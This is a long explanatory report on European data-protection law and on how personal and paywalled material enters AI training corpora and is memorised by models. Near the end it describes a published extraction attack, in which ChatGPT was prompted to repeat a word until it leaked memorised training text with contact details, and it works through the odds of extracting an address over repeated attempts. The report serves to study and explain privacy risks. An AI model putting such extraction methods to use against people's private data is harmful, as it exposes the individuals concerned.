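European law has no such exemption. A developer must justify copying Ruth's work profile, just as it must justify copying the forum post, although the profile may be easier to justify. The American approach gives developers a quick answer and avoids conflict with free speech cases such as *Sorrell*. But it depends on whether information is public, which is hard to determine for semi-public data. The European approach allows for degrees, but it gives developers less certainty because they weigh the interests themselves and a regulator may disagree years later.

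### The legitimate interests test

Scrapers can rarely rely on consent. The EDPB points out that a company collecting data from the open web has no direct relationship with the people concerned and usually cannot identify them all, let alone ask them. Posting something on an open page also does not mean agreeing that anyone may scrape it. Most private developers therefore rely on legitimate interests. This requires that the developer pursue a legitimate interest, that the use of personal data be necessary for it, and that the interests and rights of the people concerned not outweigh it.

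The interest is the easiest condition to meet. It has to be lawful, clearly stated and real rather than speculative. The EDPB's *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), which national regulators use when they assess AI models, accepts that developing a conversational agent can qualify. If a developer doesn't yet know how people will use a general-purpose model, the board recommends that it at least state the objective, such as whether the project is commercial or scientific. The opinion also includes copyright among the laws that may bear on whether an interest is lawful.

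The necessity condition is harder to meet. The developer has to show that personal data serves its purpose and that no less intrusive method would serve it equally well. No model needs any one page, so the condition only makes sense for the collection as a whole. The board suggests narrowing the collection instead of scraping a wide part of the internet, and considering software-generated synthetic data. Its opinion also suggests replacing names and email addresses in the corpus with fake ones. A model could still learn from Ruth's post how patients describe drowsiness if her nickname were replaced. But a filter that replaced every name would also remove the Taoiseach's, and a model without information about politicians would be much less useful.

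Most disputes depend on the balancing test. The developer considers how sensitive the data is, how much it is collecting, how many people the data covers and whether any are children, how those people might be affected later, and what they could reasonably expect. The board also counts the risk that people will censor themselves if they think AI companies are collecting whatever they write. If the balance goes against the developer, it can add safeguards and weigh the interests again. Safeguards include leaving out risky sources, publishing a list of scraped sites, letting people opt out before collection, and removing duplicate passages to reduce memorisation. A safeguard counts only if it goes beyond what the GDPR already requires.

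The EDPB describes one project that would generally pass. The developer trains a text model only on freely accessible material that people have manifestly made public. It also respects copyright owners' objections, limits memorisation and harmful output, helps people exercise their rights and names its sources. But a broad crawl can't meet the condition that people manifestly made the material public, because it will pick up pages like Ruth's résumé, which somebody else posted.

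### What Ruth could reasonably expect of a developer

Under the GDPR's preamble, it matters whether people can reasonably expect the processing "at the time and in the context of the collection". The EDPB's opinion lists the circumstances that regulators may consider, and the table applies them to two of Ruth's items.

| Circumstance | Work profile | Forum post |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the data was publicly available | Yes, and Ruth published it herself | Only to people who register |
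| Her relationship with the developer | None | None |
| The nature of the service | A place to be noticed by strangers | A place for patients to help each other |
| The context of the collection | Copying a page that recruiters also read | Copying a patient's account of her illness |
| The source and its privacy settings | She can hide the profile | A login, and a nickname |
| Potential further uses of the model | It might repeat her job and employer | It might connect her with epilepsy |
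| Whether she knows the data is online | Yes, she keeps it up to date | Yes, but she thinks of its readers as fellow patients |

The work profile favours the developer on most rows, while the forum post favours Ruth on nearly all of them. According to the EDPB's draft guidelines, people are generally more likely to expect others to process data that they have themselves made visible to everyone.

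The website's own rules can change whether Ruth can reasonably expect developers to scrape her profile, even if its text stays the same. In the board's example, users can reasonably expect scraping on a freely accessible platform that doesn't prohibit it and tells them it may happen. They cannot reasonably expect it if the platform blocks scrapers with robots.txt and CAPTCHAs and says that it doesn't allow AI training on users' data.

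The second example is easier to defend, because Ruth may have chosen a site for its promise to keep scrapers out. The first lets a platform weaken its users' claims by publishing a warning, as the *hiQ* ruling did, but the board also says that informing people is not enough to make processing reasonably expected. These two positions are consistent only if users could realistically have gone elsewhere, and many people can't leave the main networking site in their profession.

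The draft is surprisingly lenient about login walls. Under the draft, developers should exclude websites that clearly oppose scraping through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs, as part of the duty to collect no more than necessary. Excluding data behind a login is instead listed among the safeguards that a developer may adopt to improve its position in the balancing test. A developer that registered on the patient forum could therefore argue that it had not broken a fixed rule. It would still have trouble with the balancing test, and more trouble with the rules on health data.

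The same list covers open pages that people may not know about. One of the board's examples is an online register where anyone can look up a name, address and contact details, which is close to what the college's page has become for Ruth.

### Sensitive data collected by accident

A developer that passes the legitimate interests test is still bound by the GDPR's ban on using special categories of data, such as health data and political opinions. Scrapers can't practically get consent, and the exception for data that someone has manifestly made public doesn't cover a post written under a nickname on a site that requires a login. A large crawl will collect some sensitive data whatever the developer intends. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI*, a legal commentary, concludes that a strict reading of the ban would make large-scale AI training permanently unlawful.

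The EDPB looks to a 2019 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice, *GC and Others*, for a way to limit the ban on processing sensitive data. Four people had asked Google to remove links from the results of searches for their names, including links about a criminal conviction and a past role in the Church of Scientology. The court held that the ban applied to Google, but only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities", which in practice meant acting on request. The board thinks similar reasoning may cover a developer that collects sensitive data incidentally, if its work sufficiently resembles a search engine's and it couldn't have known in advance what it would collect.

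A developer that relies on this argument has to filter before collecting, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, and act on a plausible request from the person concerned. It also has to test whether users can extract such data from the model, filter its answers, and keep monitoring them after release. Deliberately scraping the patient forum would not qualify, because the forum consists of health data. The developer might qualify if a member had pasted Ruth's post onto an open page and a general crawler had picked it up.

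The comparison with search engines is weakest when Ruth asks for deletion. Google can remove a link from the results for her name the same afternoon. The board acknowledges that developers cannot easily delete personal data from a trained model, so for now they have to filter its answers instead. The court could be lenient with Google because Google could comply once somebody complained.

### How France, Germany and Italy have applied the rules

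France's regulator, CNIL, published guidance on scraping for AI in June 2025, a year before the EDPB's draft, and the two have much in common. CNIL accepts that developers can rely on legitimate interests to scrape, but they must set precise collection criteria beforehand, filter out data they don't need, delete any they collect anyway, and exclude sites whose operators object through robots.txt or CAPTCHAs. CNIL also recommends excluding by default sites whose subject matter makes scraping especially intrusive, a description that fits a patient forum.

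CNIL has also penalised a scraper for ignoring the difference between public and semi-public data, though not in an AI training case. KASPR, a French company, sold a browser extension that supplied the contact details of people on LinkedIn. Some of them had chosen to show those details only to their connections. In December 2024 CNIL fined the company €240,000 and held that it had no legal basis for collecting the restricted details. The decision is good news for people in Ruth's position who use a privacy setting, but the college's résumé never had one.

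In May 2025, the Higher Regional Court of Cologne considered AI training itself. It refused a consumer organisation's request for an urgent order to stop Meta from training on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The court accepted Meta's interest in developing AI and found no less intrusive method that would work as well, because training takes a great deal of data and nobody can reliably anonymise all of it. In the balancing test, the judges gave weight to Meta's safeguards. The company would use only posts that search engines could already find, and would leave out users' names and email addresses. It had also notified users, who could object or make their posts private. The judges doubted that people who posted before Meta announced its plans in June 2024 could have expected the training, but this did not change the result.

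The ruling followed a quick, preliminary review. It also concerned a company using its own platform's data, which makes it a poor precedent for scrapers. Meta could show every user a notice and an objection form, but a company that scrapes a patient forum has no way to contact the forum's members. Even on Meta's platforms, the safeguards protect people less well when they appear in other users' posts. Ruth's friend could have kept his photograph of the march out of the training data by objecting or closing his page, but Ruth may not know the photograph exists.

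Italy's regulator took the strongest action against a developer but achieved the least. According to the Garante Privacy's *Provvedimento 2 novembre 2024 n. 755* (2024), the regulator began investigating OpenAI after press reports of a ChatGPT bug on 20 March 2023. It fined the company €15 million and ordered a public awareness campaign. Nairametrics' *OpenAI fined 15 million euros for using personal data to train ChatGPT* (2024) quotes the regulator's finding that OpenAI had trained the chatbot on users' data "without having an adequate legal basis" and had not been open about it.

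A Rome court suspended the Italian regulator's decision against OpenAI in March 2025, as the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) recounts, and the Tribunale di Roma (2026) annulled it a year later. The court ruled only on jurisdiction. PPC Land's *How Europe's AI privacy rules are being gamed* reports that it never examined whether OpenAI had complied with the GDPR. Under the GDPR's one-stop-shop rule, a company answers mainly to the regulator of the member state where it has its main European base, and OpenAI had established itself in Ireland during the Italian investigation. *OpenAI's €15M ChatGPT fine, annulled in 2026* notes that Irish scrutiny of the company continues. The annulment therefore isn't evidence that OpenAI's training was lawful, but the Italian regulator's finding that it was unlawful no longer has legal force.

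### Rights that depend on knowing

Under the GDPR, a company that obtains personal data from somewhere other than the person concerned normally has to tell that person, unless doing so is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB warns commercial developers not to rely on this exception routinely, but its examples suggest that the largest scrapers will benefit most. In one, a developer that collects twenty years of posts from social media and discussion forums, without direct identifiers, can publish a notice on its website instead. In another, a developer that copies the posts of 5,000 members of a closed group, with their names and email addresses, has to inform each member.

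So Ruth is least likely to hear from the companies that collect the most. A notice on a developer's website reaches only people who already suspect that the developer has their data. The board does ask developers to name their sources as precisely as possible in the notice, and calls it good practice to publish the scraped addresses in searchable form. Ruth could then at least check whether her old college's website is listed. If the developer got its dataset from someone else, the board recommends linking to whoever scraped it and explaining how they collected the data. These are recommendations, and few developers would want to publish a list that copyright owners could use to sue them.

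The right to object has similar problems. Ruth would have to find out about each developer separately and give reasons relating to her particular situation, and the developer could refuse if it had compelling grounds. The opt-out list suggested by the board doesn't require reasons, but people have to supply the information that identifies them on a given site. To keep her forum post out of a corpus, Ruth would have to tell an AI company that she is the person behind the nickname she used to hide her identity.

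An objection has little effect on a model that has finished training. The EDPB's opinion suggests that developers wait a reasonable period between collecting a dataset and using it. The delay would help people who follow the news about AI training. For everyone else, the useful protections are those the developer applies without being asked, such as excluding patient forums and stripping out home addresses.

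### Duties at the scale of the web

Developers have the opposite complaint, that nobody who works with billions of pages can meet these duties. They cannot check every page for health data, inform millions of strangers or keep every fact up to date. The EDPB concedes much of this. It says it is "not obvious" how a developer can demonstrate compliance when it may not know whose data it holds, but insists that the developer must still do so. Privacy World's *Regulating the Irreversible* (2026), a commentary on the draft, argues that the board is unusually candid about what developers can know and undo, but has not always adjusted the requirements to match.

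A developer's ignorance of its own corpus is partly a choice, as it was for Clearview, because the developer decides how many sites to crawl and how much to spend on filtering. The board does not object to large corpora if the developer first works out what it needs. One drawback of precise criteria is that they would favour large, well-labelled sites over the obscure forums and personal pages where unusual dialects and rare knowledge are found.

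Duties that nobody can fully meet also cause a practical problem. If every large developer is in breach to some degree, regulators choose whom to pursue, and companies learn little about which precautions are worth paying for. The board would do better to separate the steps it will treat as essential, such as excluding health forums and honouring robots.txt, from those that depend on what is technically possible. The board took comments on the draft until 30 October 2026, but *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, describes major changes to the draft's structure as unlikely.

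### The proposed AI clause in the GDPR

EU legislators may settle part of the argument. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus. It would add Article 88c to the GDPR, stating that companies can rely on legitimate interests when they develop and operate AI.

The member states initially opposed the article on AI's use of personal data in their compromise text of 15 April, according to Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI*. In September, business groups complained in the *Joint Industry Letter Digital Omnibus* (2026) that the draft mentioned the idea only in a recital, part of the explanatory preamble. On 21 October, the member states agreed a position that restored the provision as Article 88bis.

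Critics and supporters disagree about how much the clause would change. noyb's *AI* (2026) calls it "digital expropriation" and says that companies' interests would automatically prevail, even over those of people who have never been their customers. Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, a German news analysis, explains that the balancing test would remain because the clause refers to the provision on legitimate interests, which includes that test. The member states also added a right to object whatever legal basis the company used. Cornelißen's reading fits the wording better. noyb has a point about the practical effect, since a regulator would have to rule against a developer under a law that names AI development as a legitimate purpose. noyb also notes that the clause's safeguards mostly repeat duties that companies already have.

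For sensitive data, the member states propose a rule close to the EDPB's. Developers could process such data only if it was incidental and residual. They would have to delete what they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep it out of the model's answers and away from third parties. Ruth's forum post would get roughly the protection that the EDPB's draft already offers, but from a statute, which courts have to follow.

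None of this is law yet. Rudl (2026) reported in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against the member states' position, though Germany had been pressing for looser rules overall. Ströbele Romero (2026) found in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that Bulgaria, Latvia and Estonia disliked the clause because the GDPR has so far avoided rules for particular technologies. The European Parliament's two lead negotiators disagree more than the governments do. Marina Kaljurand, a social democrat, rules out compromises on data protection, while Aura Salla, a conservative, wants "a real deregulation agenda" and believes Europe will never have leading technology companies without freer use of data. They are working through more than 1,500 amendments, and talks with the member states cannot start until Parliament agrees on its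 position, which it expects to do in February 2027.

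## How gated and private material ends up in training corpora

European regulators expect developers to keep some material out of their corpora, such as health forums and pages behind a login. A developer can do this only if it recognises the material, and copies aren't labelled as having come from behind a login. If a member of the patient forum pastes Ruth Keane's post onto an open blog, a crawler collects it like any other blog entry.

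Researchers and journalists have searched corpora and models for such material, but their findings are easy to misread because websites restrict access for different reasons. A newspaper uses a paywall to earn money and lets anyone who pays read its articles. The patient forum requires an account because its members discuss their health. Ruth's résumé is on an open page but contains her address. When a paywalled article turns up in a corpus, the publisher may have lost a sale, but usually nobody's privacy has suffered. A study of newspapers therefore can't show whether AI companies have trained on private conversations.

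### How gated text gets out

Many news sites send the full article to the reader's browser and only cover it there with a paywall, partly because search engines need to read an article before they can list it. A scraper can therefore collect the text without a subscription.

Readers also repost gated text on open sites. In *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?*, Fan, Sabolčec and colleagues (2025) measured how much of it remains there. They took FineWeb-Edu, a corpus drawn from Common Crawl, and removed every site whose robots.txt file disallowed AI crawlers in January 2025. The share of documents containing a run of fifty consecutive words or word pieces that also appeared in *The New York Times* fell from 0.354 to 0.267 per cent. Many of the remaining matches they inspected were republished articles. A match does not always mean that a site's own text was copied, though. Many documents also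 matched Medical Xpress, a health news site, but the matching text was material that it had itself republished.

Leaked files can reach a corpus in two ways. Someone may post stolen patient records on a public file host, where a crawler collects them like any other open page. Or a developer may deliberately download a pirate collection such as LibGen, which holds millions of books.

Mistakes can expose private material just as effectively as theft. A clinic may store photographs in an online folder that anyone with the link can open, or a forum's owner may forget to restore the login after a software upgrade. A crawler can't detect whether material was made accessible by mistake or on purpose.

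Fan and colleagues point out that Common Crawl applies a site's robots.txt rules only when it crawls the site, so pages it copied before the owner changed the rules stay in the archive.

None of these routes requires a login, so the crawler may have broken no rule, even though the text was never meant for strangers.

### Paywalled news in Common Crawl

In November 2025 Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* published an investigation of Common Crawl. According to PPC Land, Reisner found millions of articles in the archive from publications that normally charge readers, including *The Economist*, *The Wall Street Journal* and *The Atlantic* itself. Common Crawl's crawler, CCBot, had collected them from sites whose paywalls work only in the browser.

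Reisner also checked what happened when publishers asked Common Crawl to remove their content. *The New York Times* asked in July 2023, and in November its spokesperson said Common Crawl had complied, but Reisner still found many of the newspaper's articles in the archive. In December 2024 Common Crawl's lawyer told the Danish Rights Alliance, which represents publishers in Denmark, that about half of its members' content had been removed. Other publishers were told that removal was 50, then 70, then 80 per cent complete. But the storage system's records showed that no content file had changed since 2016. Common Crawl's public search tool also reported "no captures" of the *Times* site in any crawl from 2013 to 2022, although most of those crawls contained its articles. The tool gave the same false result for more than 1,000 other domains, and at least one publisher had relied on it.

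Skrenta, Common Crawl's director, replied the same day and denied that the organisation had lied to publishers or evaded access restrictions. He said that the search tool's results reflect how Common Crawl generates its indexes, and that nobody should treat them as legal confirmation of a removal.

The two sides barely disagree about how the paywalled articles got in, but Reisner has the better case on deletion. Skrenta's own explanation that nobody can edit the files without breaking them matches the storage records, and it is hard to reconcile with a lawyer's letter saying that half of the material was gone.

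The investigation shows what is in the raw archive, but not what a particular model trained on, because developers filter the archive first. Professional journalism, however, is likely to pass their filters.

Publishers have since put more pressure on Common Crawl. Bloomberg's *News Organizations Push Back Against Web Archive Used For AI* (2026) reported in April that 20 of them, including CNN and NBC, had opted out of the archive. In June another trade body, Digital Content Next, sent Common Crawl a letter demanding that it stop collecting protected articles and remove those it had. Tobitt (2026), in *US publishers tell Common Crawl to stop scraping and delete archive*, quotes the letter's complaint that "copyright law is not an opt-out regime". She also notes that one entry in Common Crawl's public opt-out list covers more than 900 news sites.

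Skrenta had told *The Atlantic* that publishers "shouldn't have put your content on the internet" if they didn't want it there. This blunt argument applies to a newspaper, which chose to publish, but not to Ruth, whose college published her résumé. She also has no trade association or lawyer to press for its removal.

### Testing a model for paywalled books

Anyone can download Common Crawl and check what it contains. Most commercial developers keep their corpora secret, so outsiders have to test the finished model instead. In a membership test, they try to infer from the model's outputs whether it was trained on a particular text.

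Rosenblat, O'Reilly and Strauss (2025), in *Beyond Public Access in LLM Pre-Training Data*, ran such a test on OpenAI's models with 34 books from O'Reilly Media, a publisher of technical manuals. The publisher offers chapters one and four of each book, and the first 1,500 characters of every other chapter, as a free preview and charges for the rest. It had no licensing agreement with OpenAI. Tim O'Reilly founded the company, and the researchers favour a market in which AI developers pay for training data, so they had an interest in the result.

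They used a method that Duarte and colleagues introduced in *DE-COP* (2024). It works like a multiple-choice exam:

1. Take a passage of about 120 words from a book and have another model write three paraphrases of it.
2. Ask the model under test which of the four versions is the original. Repeat this with the versions in all 24 possible orders, and record how often it is right.
3. Average the results for all the passages in a book.
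4. Compare books published before the model's training data ended with books published afterwards, which it should not have seen.

The last step is needed because a good model may recognise human prose by its style. A model that has seen neither group of books should do about equally well on both.

Rosenblat and colleagues summarise the comparison with a score called AUROC, the chance that the model did better on a randomly chosen older book than on a randomly chosen newer one. A score of 0.5 means that the model recognised nothing. On the paywalled text, GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, scored 0.82. GPT-3.5 Turbo, whose training data ended two years earlier, scored 0.54, and the smaller GPT-4o Mini scored 0.56.

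The score of 0.82 is good evidence that GPT-4o was trained on some of these books, but it is imprecise. Each score rests on only 24 to 26 books, and the 95 per cent confidence interval for GPT-4o runs from 0.60 to 0.96. Two of the books used as unseen controls were also doubtful, though a control that was partly in the training data would tend to shrink the difference.

The comparison between models is weaker. It might mean that OpenAI used more paywalled books for its newer model, or only that larger models memorize more of their training data. GPT-4o Mini has the same cut-off date as GPT-4o, so changes in language over time probably don't explain the result, but OpenAI has not said whether it trained both models on the same data.

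GPT-4o scored only 0.64 on the free previews. Rosenblat and colleagues don't argue strongly from this that paywalled text was especially important in its training, because the difference between free and paywalled passages was no longer statistically significant when they compared matched passages. The lower score is also less reliable because it is based on far fewer passages, 1,965 against 8,997.

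Even a perfect score would not show how OpenAI got the books. All of them were in LibGen, but passages also circulate in other book collections and on open websites. A company's own records are much better evidence. When authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement, the company had to disclose what it had done, so the judge could find that it had downloaded millions of pirated books.

The test would be even less useful to Ruth. It averaged over about 450 passages per book, while her post is a single passage that the model may have been trained on once. She would also need comparable posts written after the model's cut-off date. Unless she could run the model on her own computer, running the test would mean sending her post to the AI company.

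### What an audit found in CommonPool

Image datasets are easier to inspect because several are public. One is CommonPool, which Hong and colleagues audited. Its makers published links and captions but not the pictures, so users run a program that fetches the pictures from their original addresses. People had downloaded the dataset and its smaller versions about 2.2 million times when the researchers wrote.

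In April 2025 the researchers downloaded the smallest official version, a random one-in-a-thousand sample with 12.8 million entries. About a fifth of the links no longer worked. They used software to read any text in the remaining pictures, then used Microsoft's Presidio to flag names, addresses, card numbers and other personal details in that text and in the captions.

Presidio's flags included names in 1.3 million captions and medical information in 8,900, but many were false positives. For example, it labelled random strings of digits as bank account or identity numbers. Hong and colleagues therefore used the software only to find candidates, which they checked by hand. The table shows the two searches that produced their main estimates.

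| Step | Résumés | Faces that the makers' blurring tool missed |
|---|---|---|
| Entries searched | 12.8 million | 100,000 |
| Candidates found by software | 3,770 | 1,445 |
| Confirmed by hand | 168 | 854 |
| Estimate for all 12.8 billion entries | 136,000 to 200,000 | 100 million to 119 million |

Of the candidate résumés that still downloaded, 805 showed a legible document that wasn't obviously fake. The researchers counted a résumé only if they could also find the person online, usually on LinkedIn, with at least three matching details such as a job title or graduation year. The true total is probably higher, since they searched in English and many people have no public profile.

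Of the 168 résumés, 112 gave a postal address, and at least 11 of those were home addresses. Some also listed a disability, a criminal record, the birth dates of the applicant's children or a referee's telephone number. Most of the résumés were stored on image-hosting services, such as the servers behind Bing and Pinterest. If someone like Ruth gets a college to delete the original, other copies may remain online.

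The figure for faces sounds worse than it is. The researchers ran Amazon's face detector on pictures where the makers' tool had found no faces. Of the 1,445 candidates, 357 were drawings and 234 contained no face. Most of the real faces covered fewer than 400 pixels, which makes it harder to identify anyone. But 52 appeared with a name, and 48 belonged to children. Blurring is also optional, and the table gives the position of every face the makers' tool detected, which would help anyone trying to extract the faces.

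The audit also found credit cards with their security codes, driving licences, passports and US social security numbers. The researchers don't estimate how many of these the full dataset contains. They traced one social security number, on a military document, to a social media account in the same name, and found the picture both there and on a separate hosting site. Deleting it from the account would have left the second copy online.

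The metadata that cameras attach to pictures was another source of private material. In a sample of pictures with location tags, 28.6 per cent of the tags gave exact coordinates, and about 6 per cent of those pictures also included somebody's full name. Many people don't know that their pictures contain such data.

The audit is strong evidence that personal information from open web pages ends up in datasets despite filtering. It does not show that anyone bypassed access controls to collect that information, and some people had posted their own. It also does not show what commercial models were trained on. CommonPool overlaps heavily with LAION-5B, an earlier dataset that supplied training images for Stable Diffusion and other image generators, but most companies don't say which datasets they use.

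### Medical photographs and members-only pages

LAION-5B also provides a clear case of private material in an AI dataset. In September 2022, as Ars Technica reported, a California artist searched it for her face and found photographs her doctor had taken in 2013 for her medical file. She had signed a form limiting their use to that file. The doctor had died in 2018, and she didn't know how the pictures had reached the web. While checking her account, the reporter found thousands of other apparent patient photographs.

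When she asked how to have the pictures removed, one of LAION's authors said that was up to the website hosting them. Hong and colleagues quote the explanation that the dataset's makers "are not hosting any of these images". This is accurate, since LAION-5B, like CommonPool, is a list of links, but the list made the pictures far easier to find and gave anyone training on the dataset direct links to them.

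The artist could discover this only because someone had built a search engine for the dataset. One confirmed case and a reporter's impression of thousands more show that the dataset contained medical photographs, but not how many of them were private. Some may have come from medical journals or from patients who agreed to publication. Hong and colleagues found a similarly ambiguous case in CommonPool, a picture of an unconscious child in a hospital bed with the child's name and condition in the caption. Such pictures often came from news articles or blogs, and the parents may have consented to their publication there.

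In the same audit, one website that supplied 0.4 per cent of the sample, equivalent to about 50 million pictures in the full dataset, now shows visitors a login screen. None of its pictures would download, though all of them had when the makers assembled CommonPool in 2023. Hong and colleagues couldn't tell whether the owner added the login later or whether it already protected the site's pages in 2023 but left the picture files open to anyone with the address. The login may also protect a company's catalogue rather than anybody's privacy.

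None of these studies tried to count posts from closed groups or account-only forums. Researchers can recognise a paywalled article by its publisher, and the publisher can supply the original for comparison. Once someone has copied a post out of a closed group, it has no similar identifying mark, and researchers have no right to enter the group to find the original. If they entered anyway and copied posts to search for them in training corpora, they would be doing much of what they were investigating. Publishers also have a commercial reason to pay for such a search, while a group of a few hundred people with epilepsy does not.

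A forum could help overcome some of these problems. Its owner could search a public corpus for long runs of words from members' posts, much as Fan and colleagues did with newspaper articles, and report only the number of matches. Or it could plant an invented post behind the login and see whether it surfaced, as Reddit did when it suspected Perplexity. Either method would be a start, though it would find only word-for-word copies.

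### The spread of opt-outs

Most websites had no rules about AI until ChatGPT appeared. In *Consent in Crisis*, Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024) traced how that changed across about 14,000 web domains behind three widely used corpora, C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma. About 4,000 of the domains were the largest sources in those corpora, and the rest were a random sample. For each domain, they collected monthly copies of the robots.txt file and terms of service from the Internet Archive, dating from January 2016 to April 2024.

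"Consent in Crisis" measured crawling restrictions by the share of a corpus's tokens that came from sites fully blocking at least one of the main AI or archive crawlers. That share rose from about 1 per cent in mid-2023 to between 5 and 7 per cent by April 2024. Among the largest sources, it rose from less than 3 per cent to between 20 and 33 per cent over the same year. News sites contributed most to the increase, followed by forums and social media.

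Site owners' choices were inconsistent. Among the largest sources in C4, sites with 25.9 per cent of the tokens blocked OpenAI, compared with 13.3 per cent each for Anthropic and Common Crawl, and 4.1 per cent for Meta. Blocking OpenAI while allowing CCBot achieves little, since OpenAI has trained on Common Crawl's archive. Terms of service were also much stricter than robots.txt files, restricting crawling for 45 per cent of all the tokens in C4, but most crawlers don't read them. A forum may therefore tell its members that it forbids scraping while its robots.txt file allows every crawler.

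Longpre and colleagues expected a further 2 to 4 per cent of tokens to come under full restrictions by April 2025. Fan and colleagues' figure of 8 per cent for January 2025 is consistent with this, though it comes from a different corpus. PPC Land, counting websites instead of tokens, reported that 5 per cent of the thousand most popular sites blocked OpenAI's crawler in August 2023 and 35.7 per cent did a year later. The restrictions have since spread to archives that don't build AI models, which also affects the historians who use them. Techdirt reported in June 2026 that more than 340 American local news sites were limiting the Internet Archive's access because they feared AI companies would take their articles from it.

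These figures describe what site owners want, which is only loosely related to what the people whose data is on those sites want. Longpre and colleagues do not treat the absence of a restriction as consent. A restriction doesn't necessarily show concern for privacy either, because a site may block crawlers to sell its users' posts.

### What a model loses when developers honour opt-outs

Developers could obey these files, and Fan and colleagues tested how that would affect model performance. They trained small language models from scratch on 100 billion tokens each. One drew on all of FineWeb-Edu, and another drew only on sites that allowed AI crawlers.

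The unrestricted model averaged 42.5 per cent on ten standard tests of general knowledge and reasoning, and the restricted one averaged 42.8 per cent, which is no real difference. A third model, whose training data also excluded 1,158 news publishers, averaged 42.6 per cent. Fan and colleagues think that republished articles and other sources made up for the excluded material. The restricted model did worse on facts stored in tables and lists, and on questions containing deliberately falsified claims.

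The clearest loss was in medicine. In a second experiment, the researchers took a model trained on 1.6 trillion tokens from permitted sites and trained it on another 100 billion. Adding back the medical sites that had opted out raised its score on a biomedical research test from 61.4 to 63.0 per cent, and on a test of public health and science from 44.5 to 46.9. A shorter version of the experiment showed no gain on the biomedical test.

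These models have 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training, while GPT-3 had 175 billion. Larger models can retain more detail, so they may lose more when developers exclude a source. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants developers to respect robots.txt, but it may not hold for the largest commercial models.

If a model does almost as well without sites that object, a developer will find it harder to defend indiscriminate scraping with the common argument that it needs the personal data on those sites, as the GDPR's necessity condition requires. The argument applies only indirectly to Ruth, because the sites that opted out were mostly publishers. The experiments didn't test what happens when a developer leaves out patient forums, or strips home addresses from the pages it keeps.

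Honouring opt-outs may even slightly increase the share of personal material in a corpus. When Fan and colleagues removed sites that had opted out, the share of news articles fell and the share of personal blogs rose. Publishers have staff who know about robots.txt files, while many bloggers have never heard of them.

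## What a trained model keeps about people, and whether its source can be traced

Suppose a crawler collected Ruth Keane's résumé, which includes her home address, and every filter let it through. A model trained on the résumé may still be unable to produce the address. Most training text can't be recovered from a model, though a few passages can be, almost word for word.

### How training leaves a trace

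A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts, and they start as random values. The model receives passages in batches and assigns a probability to each token that actually comes next. The lower that probability, the larger the error. The training software calculates whether raising or lowering each weight slightly would have reduced the error, adjusts every weight by a tiny amount in that direction, and moves on to the next batch.

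Passages that share a pattern shift a model's weights in the same direction, so the model learns the pattern. Thousands of résumés teach it that a postal address tends to follow a name. Ruth's address adds one small shift, and many later batches shift the same weights for unrelated reasons. The model ends up slightly better at résumés in general, and usually nobody can recover her address from it.

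Repetition works against this fading. If thirty websites carry the same page, the model trains on it thirty times and can reduce its error by fitting that exact sequence. Distinctive strings, such as a long customer number or an odd nickname, are also at risk of being memorized because no general pattern predicts them. The error stays high until the weights fit the string itself, which may take only a few copies. The Swiss law firm VISCHER (2024) concludes that a language model contains only the few pieces of personal data that occurred frequently in its training.

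Ruth's address is probably safe in this respect if it appears only on her college's page. Someone whose address harassers have posted on dozens of forums is much more exposed.

### Why the number of attempts matters

Chatbots usually choose their words partly at random, so the same question can get different answers, and one failed attempt to extract an address doesn't prove that a model cannot produce it. *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (2024) proposes measuring the chance of getting an item at least once in a given number of attempts.

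Let p be the chance that one attempt reproduces the item exactly. If the attempts are independent, the chance that all n of them fail is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

If each attempt to extract an address from a model has a probability of 0.001 of succeeding, the chance that 1,000 attempts all fail is 0.999^1,000, or about 0.37. A stranger who asks 1,000 times therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of getting the address at least once. The average is one success per 1,000 attempts, but some runs produce the address two or three times and others not at all. *Characterizing Memorization in Diffusion Language Models* (2026) solves the same formula for the number of attempts. Using that version, the stranger would need 2,995 attempts for a 95 per cent chance of success.

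| Chance in one attempt | 10 attempts | 1,000 attempts | 1 million attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35.2% | 99% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.1% | 63% |

The figure in the first row comes from *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), which measured how readily Llama 1, an early Meta model, completes the "careless people" passage from *The Great Gatsby*. The probability of a whole sequence, p, is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so anyone who can see those probabilities can calculate p directly, without prompting the model a million times. An address of eight tokens, each with a probability of 42 per cent, has a p of about 0.001.

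This matters for any claim that a model is anonymous. A developer who asks for Ruth's address ten times and never sees it has shown very little, because a script can easily ask thousands of times. But the formula also overstates the danger in one way, because a stranger who gets her address once in 1,000 answers also has up to 999 wrong ones and can't use the formula to tell which is right. He would need to notice that one address kept recurring, or check the candidates against another source.

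### What researchers have recovered from models

The best-known extraction of training data from a chatbot dates from 2023, when researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever. It eventually stopped and produced other text, some of which was copied from its training data and included people's contact details. For about $200, the researchers collected more than 10,000 distinct memorised passages. The attack showed that fine-tuning a model to behave like an assistant had hidden memorised text without removing it. OpenAI blocked the method soon afterwards, so the attack is poor evidence about the models people use now.

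Later work uses models with public training data, because researchers need that data to confirm that an address is real and that the model has seen it. In *Personal Information Parroting in Language Models*, Subramani, Ghate and Diab (2026) manually checked 483 email addresses, phone numbers and IP addresses (numbers that identify devices on the internet). They gave models from the openly documented Pythia family the text that came just before each item and recorded whether the model reproduced the item exactly. The largest model they tested did so for 13.6 per cent of the items and the smallest for 2.7 per cent.

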